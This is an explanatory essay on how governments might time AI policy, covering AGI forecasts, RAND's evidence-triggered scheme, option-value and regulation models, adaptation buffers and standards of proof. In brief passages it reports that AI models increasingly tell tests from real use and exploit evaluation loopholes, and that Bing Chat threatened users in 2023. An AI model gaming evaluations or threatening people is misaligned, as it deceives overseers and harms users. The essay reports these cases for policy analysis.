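# Steady innovation funding and evidence-triggered safety measures: how to time AI policy in each domain

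## What does it mean to time each policy to its own kind of evidence?

Governments fund artificial intelligence (AI) research and computing, test new models for dangerous abilities, regulate the companies that build them, and plan for workers whose jobs AI may take over. Any of these policies can come too early or too late. A safety rule written too early may guard against a danger that never appears, or against the wrong version of it, and then remain in force, while one written too late may follow an accident it could have prevented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve fast, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

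Good forecasts would ease the dilemma. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Timelines for AGI differ by decades. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's survey from April and May 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026) reports on experts who think that superintelligent AI, well beyond human ability, may arrive as soon as 2027.

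AI timelines also change faster than governments plan. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that within three months Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An AI company reaches this milestone when it would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) A policy with a date built into it inherits the forecast's error, and recent errors have been large enough to give little reason to rely on any one date. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, except the leaders of AI companies, who had expected slightly faster progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054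 for AI solving an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution its AI had found to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Gopal Sarma, Sunny Bhatt, Michael Jacob and Rachel Steratore of RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose a way to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) without settling when it will arrive. They reviewed the main methods of forecasting AGI, judged the field immature, and asked what kind of evidence, if any, each policy should wait for. They would fund innovation continuously, adopt safety and security measures in response to demonstrated capabilities, and set employment policy in response to observed economic effects.

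Language models wrote most of the paper. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher supplied outlines, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and later Claude Opus 4.5, produced drafts. The team checked and revised these over many rounds. The human reviewers caught wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, and each co-author checked every reference in a final pass. Sarma and colleagues disclose all this and describe the result as a synthesis of public literature, without original empirical research. Their advice on timing therefore rests on reasoning, since no trial of the rule or systematic comparison of past policies supports it.

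### Three stages of an AI capability

The rule depends on separating three stages that Sarma and colleagues think forecasters often confuse. A capability exists once a system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Operational deployment comes when companies put the capability into widely used products or everyday work. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable at a significant scale.

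Years can pass between one stage and the next. Electric power is the standard precedent. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Firms had to reorganise before the new machinery made them more productive, and economists expect other general-purpose technologies to need similar complementary investment. Regulation, liability, robotics and public opposition can add further delay. There is some early evidence of a similar lag with AI. In a randomised trial that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are old now, but the gap between AI's capabilities and its economic effects has lasted. By Todd's count, forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in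 mathematics and coding, but most of them correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026.

The precedent has limits. Software is available immediately to anyone with an internet connection, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI system might also help remove the obstacles to its own deployment. Sarma and colleagues therefore keep the three stages to specify what a forecast is about, but warn against assuming that the gaps between them will be as long as before.

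Used that way, the stages resolve some disagreements about timelines. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation requires deployment as well as ability, which explains some of the 69-year gap. The wording of the questions probably explains some of it too, since Sarma and colleagues note that framing the same milestone differently can shift estimates by ten to 15 years.

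Within the earliest stage, it also matters for policy whether a capability merely exists or has been demonstrated. A *capability demonstration* is a test or event showing that an AI system can do something, whether or not the system is in wide use. Sarma and colleagues use this term and "capability existence" almost interchangeably, but a system can have a capability for some time before anyone demonstrates it. They concede that controlled tests may fail to establish the broad, real-world capabilities that cause most concern. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A government can respond only to capabilities that somebody has demonstrated, so if the tests are poor, a policy that waits for demonstrations will start late without anyone knowing it.

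### The rule and its reasons

Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, because a dangerous ability can do harm long before it is widely used. Their example is a model that can help design dangerous pathogens, which is a concern once it exists, whether or not anyone sells access to it. They add that policy should also consider whether the new ability meaningfully changes existing risks. In cybersecurity, this depends on the attacker-defender balance, meaning whether a change in technology helps attackers more than defenders. In biosecurity, it depends on whether existing safeguards still work. A *safeguard* is any barrier that makes misuse harder, whether inside a model, such as refusing certain requests, or outside it, such as screening DNA orders.

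Showing that a model has an ability takes different evidence from showing that the ability changes the risk. A laboratory test can show that a model finds flaws in software. To tell whether the same model shifts the balance between attackers and defenders, a government has to know something about both groups in the real world and the practical obstacles between them. Learning this uses up some of the warning time that the test provided.

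Warning time matters most for *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release. Users can remove its built-in safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on a company's servers, and they can run it where nobody monitors them. Testing after release is therefore too late for most remedies that depend on the developer. Sarma and colleagues want all frontier systems, the most advanced models of the day, to undergo security-relevant testing before deployment. This requires trusted access to the models and officials with the technical skill to assess them.

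They also advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They reason that a dangerous capability does far more harm when it finds a government unprepared than a testing programme does when it starts too early. This advice brings timelines back into the part of the rule that is meant to rely on evidence instead. The argument is persuasive for testing programmes, which are useful anyway. It is much weaker for early restrictions on what companies may build or release, because a mistaken restriction can also do a lot of damage.

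Innovation policy has no trigger. Support for research, computing infrastructure and the training of specialists should continue whatever anyone believes about timelines because, as Sarma and colleagues argue, these investments mature slowly. Research programmes take years to produce results, a supply of skilled people needs sustained cultivation, and large computing facilities take a long time to procure and build. A government that starts and stops funding with each new forecast disrupts this work and may lose ground to steadier competitors. This argument supports steady funding, whether the budget is small or large. It is also in tension with a point from an earlier chapter of the same work, that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up the development they predict. If private money has that effect, public money can too, and it can hasten the capabilities that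 the security agencies are watching for.

Policy on jobs, education and training can wait for observed effects, because a government can measure job losses, wage changes and shifts in productivity and fit its response to the size of the problem. Sarma and colleagues state that this approach assumes disruption unfolds over years. If AI quickly automates a broad range of mental work, retraining and job changes may not be enough, because comparable new jobs may not appear soon enough.

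Even in the slower case, governments can delay only the activation of these policies. More generous unemployment insurance needs room in the budget, retraining programmes need capacity, and benefits that workers can carry from one job to the next need a legal framework. The *lead time*, from deciding on a measure until it works, therefore includes years of legislation and administration. A government that started building only when displacement showed up in the statistics would leave workers without protection during the transition. There is also a political reason to start early, as Sarma and colleagues argue that public support for innovation spending depends on credible commitments to manage the disruption that follows.

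Sarma and colleagues admit that in practice the categories "are not cleanly separable". One demonstration may both raise a security concern and change investment priorities, and a company's decision to deploy a system may depend on the social effects it anticipates. AI that can do AI research, for example, is a success for innovation policy and a warning for security policy, and it may also threaten the jobs of the engineers whose work it takes over. Under the rule, one agency would fund such work without a pause, another would respond to the first convincing test, and a third would wait for employment data. Sarma and colleagues defend the distinction on the modest ground that it helps match the tempo and character of a response to the development. They do not say which response should take priority when one agency's undercuts another's.

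### Preparing too little and preparing too much

The dispute behind the rule is whether preparing too little for near-term AGI is a worse mistake than preparing too much. Many people argue that it is, and that governments should therefore plan for near-term AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, systems may fail where the stakes are high, regulation may become chaotic, and unprepared countries may lose their position to nations with a more coherent strategy. They add that if it arrives only in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will only have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

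They weigh this against the harms of excessive precaution. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems or beneficial uses of AI. Badly designed rules can impose compliance costs that large companies bear more easily than start-ups, obstruct open-source development, and cripple the defensive use of existing AI tools. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. These harms are diffuse and slow to appear, so a government can easily give them too little weight compared with a vivid disaster. The argument from asymmetry also has no natural limit, because it can justify almost any further spending on precaution if the possible catastrophe is large enough.

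Sarma and colleagues propose sorting policies by how much each depends on a timeline. They would give priority to investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some quite different technology. For governments, these are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, the means to track trends in capability, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on some timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements depend on the assumption that powerful systems are close, while a wait-and-see approach to workforce adjustment depends on the assumption that they are not. Governments should state such assumptions openly and plan to reassess them as evidence comes in.

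Sorting policies by whether they depend on a timeline settles only the easier part of the dispute. Hardly anyone objects to governments having competent evaluators, who also help them judge later evidence. The harder choices concern measures with serious downsides, and most of those depend on a timeline. The sorting also reveals a weakness in the rule. One of its main parts is waiting for observed effects on jobs, and under the classification that Sarma and colleagues use, this is a bet on longer timelines. They reduce the risk by asking governments to build the systems needed for adjustment in advance. A government that waits without doing so is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that powerful AI will arrive later.

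The shortest timelines make the scheme harder to carry out. When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. Many of the recommended preparations would then not be ready in time, and there might be too little time to gather evidence and adjust policy. AI systems that speed up AI research could also make fast progress inside a laboratory before outsiders see any effect. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should begin at once and prioritize whatever they can carry out quickly.

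### Triggers and trip wires

Policymakers who wait for evidence before acting need a way to recognise it. A *trigger* is an observable condition, named in advance, that starts a policy action or a review. A *trip wire* is a trigger that sets off a fixed response automatically. Sarma and colleagues give advice that is not entirely consistent on how firmly to bind a policy to such conditions.

In their summary, they ask decision-makers to set explicit triggers for reassessment, based on concrete, observable indicators. Their two examples are AI systems completing software engineering projects of several weeks on their own, and AI systems having substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research. Either event would require planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. The second may not be far off. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI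 companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying that those companies are close to fully automating AI research.

In Chapter 6, on strategy, Sarma and colleagues are more wary. They list five areas to watch: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the share of AI research that AI performs, measurable economic value, investment in computing power, and sensitive capabilities such as those relevant to cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each, they describe the current state, an indicator, and the question that progress would bear on. They set no thresholds and caution against treating the indicators as trip wires. AI systems have already passed professional exams, scored nearly perfectly on tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, and gained users very quickly, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute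 their significance once they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues value the indicators for steady assessment and a shared vocabulary, without a commitment to particular responses.

The two passages agree if the summary's triggers only start a review. A government would then promise in advance to reconsider its assumptions but remain free to decide what to do next. This is sensible for general planning. It suits the security part of the rule less well, because the security measures themselves should follow demonstrated capabilities, and somebody has to decide which demonstration is enough. Sarma and colleagues cite the safety frameworks of leading AI companies as an application of their reasoning, and those frameworks do tie stronger protections to specific dangerous capabilities in advance.

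Even the mildest trigger runs into measurement problems. The companies that do AI research hold the best data on how much of it AI performs, and Sarma and colleagues expect individual companies to hesitate to share those data for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity. More automation also need not mean faster progress, since a company may need it just to keep its present pace. Descriptions of the current state of AI also go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues' entry on reasoning puts the leading models well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but by Todd's figures AI's score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts to forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80 percent success. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4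 hours, and a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. An annual review would miss changes this fast, so Sarma and colleagues call for real-time monitoring.

Their historical evidence against trip wires supports more than one conclusion. Several milestones passed without a dramatic change in policy, which they take as a sign that thresholds are hard to define and that a threshold's meaning depends on context. But passing a bar exam was never good evidence of danger, so a government that ignored it may have judged correctly. Little may also have happened because no government had promised to act when a milestone arrived, in which case the same history is a reason to make firmer commitments.

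## When should a government act before the evidence is in, and when should it wait?

An evidence trigger is useful only where waiting for evidence is wise. A government should sometimes act on little more than a suspicion, and sometimes wait even though the danger is probably real. The choice depends mostly on whether the damage or the policy is reversible, how fast evidence arrives, whether it comes from waiting or only from using the technology, and how long the measure takes to work.

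Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this timing problem the "dilemma of control". "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes the later difficulty partly to politics, because people and institutions adapt to a technology and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct attempts to control it.

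Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this. He advised governments to prefer decisions they can reverse or correct, and to preserve their ability to control a technology after it has spread. He thought long lead times were one reason mature technologies are hard to change.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that it arises in decisions about whether to develop wild land, because development can be postponed but not undone. If people may yet learn how much the land is worth undisturbed, preserving it has an additional value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits misses. This holds even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk, because the value comes from being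 able to use the information when it arrives.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a simple numerical example of a firm deciding when to build a factory. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 percent. If the firm builds now, it can expect revenue worth $1,100 in today's money, a gain of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain is $386 in today's money, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86.

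The firm does better to wait here because it cannot get its $800 back and can postpone the decision. If it had to build now or never, it should build. The firm earns nothing while it waits, so if the factory cost less than $642, the lost revenue would outweigh the option value and the firm should build at once.

In regulation, the same reasoning can favour either waiting or acting now. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes two considerations that a traditional cost-benefit analysis ignores. A policy to cut pollution commits society to costs that nobody can recover, such as spending on filters for coal-fired power stations, and this is a reason to wait, but pollution also does lasting damage, which is a reason to act now.

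In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years society will learn whether that damage has fallen to $10 or risen to $30, which are equally likely. Waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage is high is better than acting now by $87 million, even though a traditional analysis favours acting now, with a net gain of $500 million. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs, while the additional pollution costs $1.243 billion. The result depends on how long the pollutant lasts. Pindyck assumed that 2 percent of it disappears each year. If only 1 percent does, the additional pollution costs $1.492 billion, and acting now is better by $162 million.

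Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting in this model. If the damage per ton will become either nothing or $40, with the average still $20, waiting is better by $506 million. This result depends only on the good outcome, because that is when a government would regret having acted early. But the pollution builds up gradually, so a policy adopted in year ten still prevents most of the harm. The result does not support waiting when a late measure would prevent very little.

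Political inflexibility can also make a policy hard to reverse. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, groups it with sunk costs and notes that together they often affect the timing of policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. Sims then re-examines this finding for cases with a tipping point, beyond which the damage becomes irreversible. On this view, a law that costs little to obey can still be a major commitment if legislators never revisit it.

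For AI, the balance depends on the measure. A government can close a testing programme and lose only what it has spent. A law that keeps a whole class of models off the market causes losses that repeal does not recover, such as the research that nobody did in the meantime. A company that delays releasing a model's parameters for three months can end the delay at any time, but it cannot take back the release. Option value therefore favours early testing and short delays before irreversible releases, and counts against broad restrictions on thin evidence. An expiry date makes early action less risky if legislators are willing to let the law lapse.

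### Evidence from waiting and evidence from use

In Pindyck's examples, information arrives as time passes. Some evidence about AI does too, as researchers study existing models. Other evidence appears only when many people use a system, so a government cannot get it by holding the technology back and waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, analyse the case in which evidence accumulates just by waiting. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as widespread misuse. A disaster would damage every sector that uses the technology, in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors could not switch back. Nobody knows at the outset whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes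 it less likely that one is coming.

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a planner acting for society as a whole should let a sector switch once

N − O > p × λ × η × [O / (r − h) + (d − 1) × N / (r − g)].

N and O are the sector's present output with the new and the old technology, and p is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead. If one does, it strikes at a yearly rate of λ, and η is the chance that the sector then cannot switch back. The damage is d times the new technology's output, r is the discount rate, and g and h are the growth rates of the new and the old technology. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss, which consists of the old technology's future output and the damage beyond what the new technology produces. As p falls and N rises relative to O, more sectors pass the test, starting with those where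 d is smallest.

In their numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 percent. A disaster, if one is coming, strikes after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector, and if it grows by 3.8 percent, almost 60 years. With these figures in the formula, no sector should adopt the new technology for roughly the first 18 years if it grows by 2.6 percent, by which time the probability of disaster has fallen to about 9 percent. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the first sectors should adopt it after about nine years, but the last should wait much longer.

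In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because greater capability also means greater damage, and a few years' delay sacrifices little when future output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it. The effect on damage appears in the last term of the formula, which grows without limit as g approaches r. The result reverses when damage is smaller than the output from the new technology, and faster growth is then a reason to adopt sooner. The advice therefore depends on the size of the possible disaster, about which experts disagree. Acemoglu and Lensman add that any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

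Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems, but it requires detailed knowledge of the damage in each. A uniform tax can delay adoption but cannot change its order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors choose whether to use the technology and bars the others from it until a set date. In their model, some version of this policy always improves on no regulation. This supports setting the timing separately for each domain, as Sarma and colleagues do, though the model divides the economy by potential damage and not by type of policy.

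The weakest assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis, when applied to AI, is that evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They concede that early use may raise the risk or speed up learning, and that experiments in a few sectors might then be worthwhile. They also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. Another problem is that they treat every quiet year as evidence that the same underlying danger is less likely. New AI models can do things their predecessors could not, so several quiet years with weaker models are poor evidence of how dangerous the next model will be.

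Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both sources of evidence. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it can never scale it back down. The company learns by doing, because a larger scale reveals new effects, and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. Learning by doing risks irreversibly expanding something dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

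The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also keener to expand, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain. The regulator does not know what the company is learning or exactly how its interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy with the best worst-case result, where the company's knowledge and interests are as unfavourable as they can be.

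They prove that an "adaptive speed limit" achieves this. The regulator caps the scale the company may reach in each period and moves the cap as evidence comes in. It sets each cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own evidence. The company may choose any scale up to the cap. If the company expands to the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it has learned something discouraging or sees a benefit in waiting to learn more. A company that is keener than society to expand would hold back only for reasons that should also justify restraint from society's point of view, so its restraint never leaves society worse off.

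Their other theorem addresses the possibility that a regulator may announce one policy and later prefer another. A company that expects this will adjust its behaviour. Where the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy that offers the same guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to abandon. Trip wires often require a government to bind itself in advance. The theorem assumes that the regulator keeps pursuing society's interest, so its result does not cover a regulator that gives way to lobbying.

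Slower expansion can also allow more time for safety research and new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a bad technology can become good over time, but does so less easily at large scale. They do not say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them, and they doubt that AI needs such limits yet. They judge the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in "giant AI experiments" to have been premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. They made that judgement with hindsight, and a good outcome does not prove that the risk was small. Their model also has only one company, so it does not cover what happens when a rival in another country expands without a limit.

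The two models suggest why security policy and employment policy should rely on different evidence. Evaluators can learn much about an AI system's ability to find software flaws through laboratory tests, which are a form of very small-scale use, but they can't learn how AI affects wages that way. A government can therefore gather evidence about a dangerous capability while holding it back, but it has to accept some deployment before it can observe the effects on jobs.

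A government can also let companies proceed and hold them liable for any harm they cause. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, depending on the size of the potential harm relative to the benefits. Liability uses the best evidence because a court rules after the harm has happened. But it deters poorly when the harm exceeds the company's assets or can't be traced to the company. The gravest misuse of AI could meet both conditions.

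### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on p, the probability of danger. Suppose a government can take full measures now, which cost 10 and prevent all loss. If it waits unprepared and the danger is real, it loses 100. It can also prepare, for instance by training inspectors and drafting a law, at a cost of 2. If the danger then proves real, completing the measures and covering the harm done in the meantime costs another 20. The expected costs are 10 for acting now, 100p for waiting and 2 + 20p for preparing.

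| Probability of danger | Wait unprepared | Prepare | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 40% | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 60 | 14 | 10 |

Waiting has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is below 2.5 percent, the point at which 100p equals 2 + 20p. Preparing is best from there up to 40 percent, where 2 + 20p reaches 10, and acting now is best above that. At 10 percent, waiting and acting now each have an expected loss of 10. Preparing reduces this to 4, so the option to respond later is worth 6 even after subtracting the loss from preparing. The range in which preparing is best is wide enough that an official who puts the danger at 5 percent and one who puts it at 35 percent should choose the same policy.

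The example assumes that early measures work perfectly, but a government that acts early has to design them before it knows what the danger looks like. If they would prevent only 80 percent of the loss, acting now would cost 10 + 20p, and preparing would be cheaper at every probability. The example also leaves out false alarms, which would make preparing more expensive, and the option of repealing an early measure to save part of its cost. Finally, it counts a loss of 100 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10, but a government especially anxious to avoid catastrophe would act at lower probabilities.

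The example's most important omission is time, because it assumes that a prepared government always sees the danger soon enough. If the government does so in only half of cases and otherwise loses the full 100, preparing costs 2 + 60p and is the cheapest choice only when the probability of danger is between 5 and about 13 percent. If the chance of seeing the danger in time falls below one in four, preparing is never the cheapest choice. The government should then act now if the probability of danger is above 10 percent and wait if it is below.

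### Will the measure work in time?

That chance depends on how long only a few actors have a dangerous capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed restricting access to chips and models to keep criminals and terrorists from getting AI they could use for catastrophic attacks.

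Toner argues that training the best AI model of the day becomes more expensive over time, but reaching any fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on access to a given AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year. She therefore wants governments to use the buffer before a capability becomes widely available to strengthen society's defences.

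Wide availability sets a deadline for these defences. Suppose that someone first demonstrates a dangerous capability at month zero, and that it becomes widely available B months later. A government whose trigger is the demonstration needs D months to notice it, interpret it and decide what to do. The measure it chooses has a lead time of L months and so starts to work in month D + L. It is in time only if

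D + L ≤ B.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the buffer is 12 months, the decision takes four and the lead time is 14. The measure then takes effect in month 18, six months after the capability has become widely available. Even a trip wire that cut the decision time to zero would leave the measure two months late. When the lead time alone exceeds the buffer, a government that waits for the demonstration will act too late, however quickly it decides. An if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, has the same limit unless someone has started work on the safeguards beforehand.

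Preparation can shorten the lead time. If the government has already passed the law and trained the staff, the remaining work might take six months, and the measure would take effect in month ten. The government can also lengthen the buffer. Toner supports modest delays in the spread of new capabilities, such as the months or years that now pass before anyone releases an openly available equivalent of a leading model. In the example, six more months of buffer would be just enough, even without preparation. Finally, the government can start work at an earlier sign. Toner would like better forecasts of specific capabilities, and she welcomes trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. A reliable sign six months before the demonstration would help as much as six more months of buffer. But earlier signs are usually less reliable, so a government that acts on them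 will respond to more false alarms.

This condition is hard to meet because competitors may already be catching up before anyone demonstrates the capability. If evaluators take three months to discover what a model can do, a 12-month head start leaves a buffer of nine months, and a prepared government that is ready in month ten is too late. No one knows the length of the buffer in advance, either. If 6, 12 and 18 months are equally likely, a measure that works from month ten is in time in two cases out of three. In the earlier example of costs, preparing would then be cheapest between about 4 and 17 percent, instead of between 2.5 and 40 percent.

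Toner says her strategy may fail. Governments may face several new threats at once, or a new technique may suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits the argument to misuse. Societies have long experience of adapting to criminals using powerful tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than people, and she is much less hopeful that they can adapt to such machines. A buffer also doesn't protect against whoever has the capability first, including a spy or a dishonest employee at the company that built it.

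Delay and defence are both useful under this condition, because delay increases B and defences built early reduce L. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also proposed combining them. It argues that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Governments should therefore also reduce the harm a capability does at any given level of spread.

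### How much proof should a government require?

Whether a government acts in time also depends on how much evidence it demands. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and insisted that regulation rest on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had written to him that little scientific evidence showed advanced models could cause mass casualties. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, took a more qualified position, arguing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers want to pursue "highly committal" policy.

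*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes all three and replies that a high standard of evidence can stop a government from gathering the evidence it asks for. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what went wrong. If lawmakers refuse to require such reports until they have proof of danger, the proof may stay inside the companies. Bengio and colleagues, in describing an "evidence dilemma", treat the slow arrival of evidence as a fact that governments must cope with, but Casper and colleagues point out that it is partly a result of policy.

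They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Researchers find it easier to measure what a model does in a test than what it does to society, and many of them have received money from the companies that regulation would affect. Past records also can't include unprecedented failures. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected warnings partly because of those successes. A quiet year is therefore not always good news, because a record of safe operation is informative only about failures that would probably have happened by then.

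Casper and colleagues argue that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and fossil fuels. They compare statements by opponents of AI regulation with 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and the wording is strikingly similar. This history is a good reason to ask who is calling for more research and who pays for it. It does not show that the danger from AI is real, since a weak case for regulation would attract the same objections. Researchers had already documented serious harm from tobacco, whereas the evidence for AI's most catastrophic risks is still much more limited.

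The two sides have since moved closer together. After his veto, Newsom commissioned a study, with Bommasani as one of its lead writers. The study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), treats observed harm as one kind of evidence alongside modelling, simulations, historical cases and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave. It also recommends generating more evidence through publication requirements for companies, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues want much the same, and list 15 regulatory goals for identifying and studying risks. Both groups would let a government require information before it has proof of danger.

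They still disagree about restrictions, and the worked example helps here. A government that can only act or wait should act once the probability of danger exceeds the cost of the measure divided by the loss it prevents. With a cost of 10 and a loss of 100, that threshold is 10 percent, so requiring danger to be more likely than not would be five times too strict. If the measure cost 60, the threshold would be 60 percent, and the same requirement would be too lax. Bommasani and his co-authors are right that costly commitments need stronger evidence, but the required strength also falls as the possible loss grows, so no single standard of proof can suit every AI policy.

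Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AGI are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit harm and help society recover, whichever danger turns out to be real. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a related case against drastic measures, concluding that the more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger its justification must be. It cites nuclear nonproliferation, which has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable to some degree only because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

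The objection to probabilities most weakens the case for burdensome restrictions, which may depend on whether the chance of harm is 5 percent or 50 percent. It matters much less for cheap preparation, which is sound over a wide range of probabilities. Resilience also raises the problem of timing, because better hospitals and more secure software take years to build. A government that wants them ready for a new danger has to begin before anyone has demonstrated that danger. It also has to decide which defences to fund, which requires at least a rough view of which dangers are likely.

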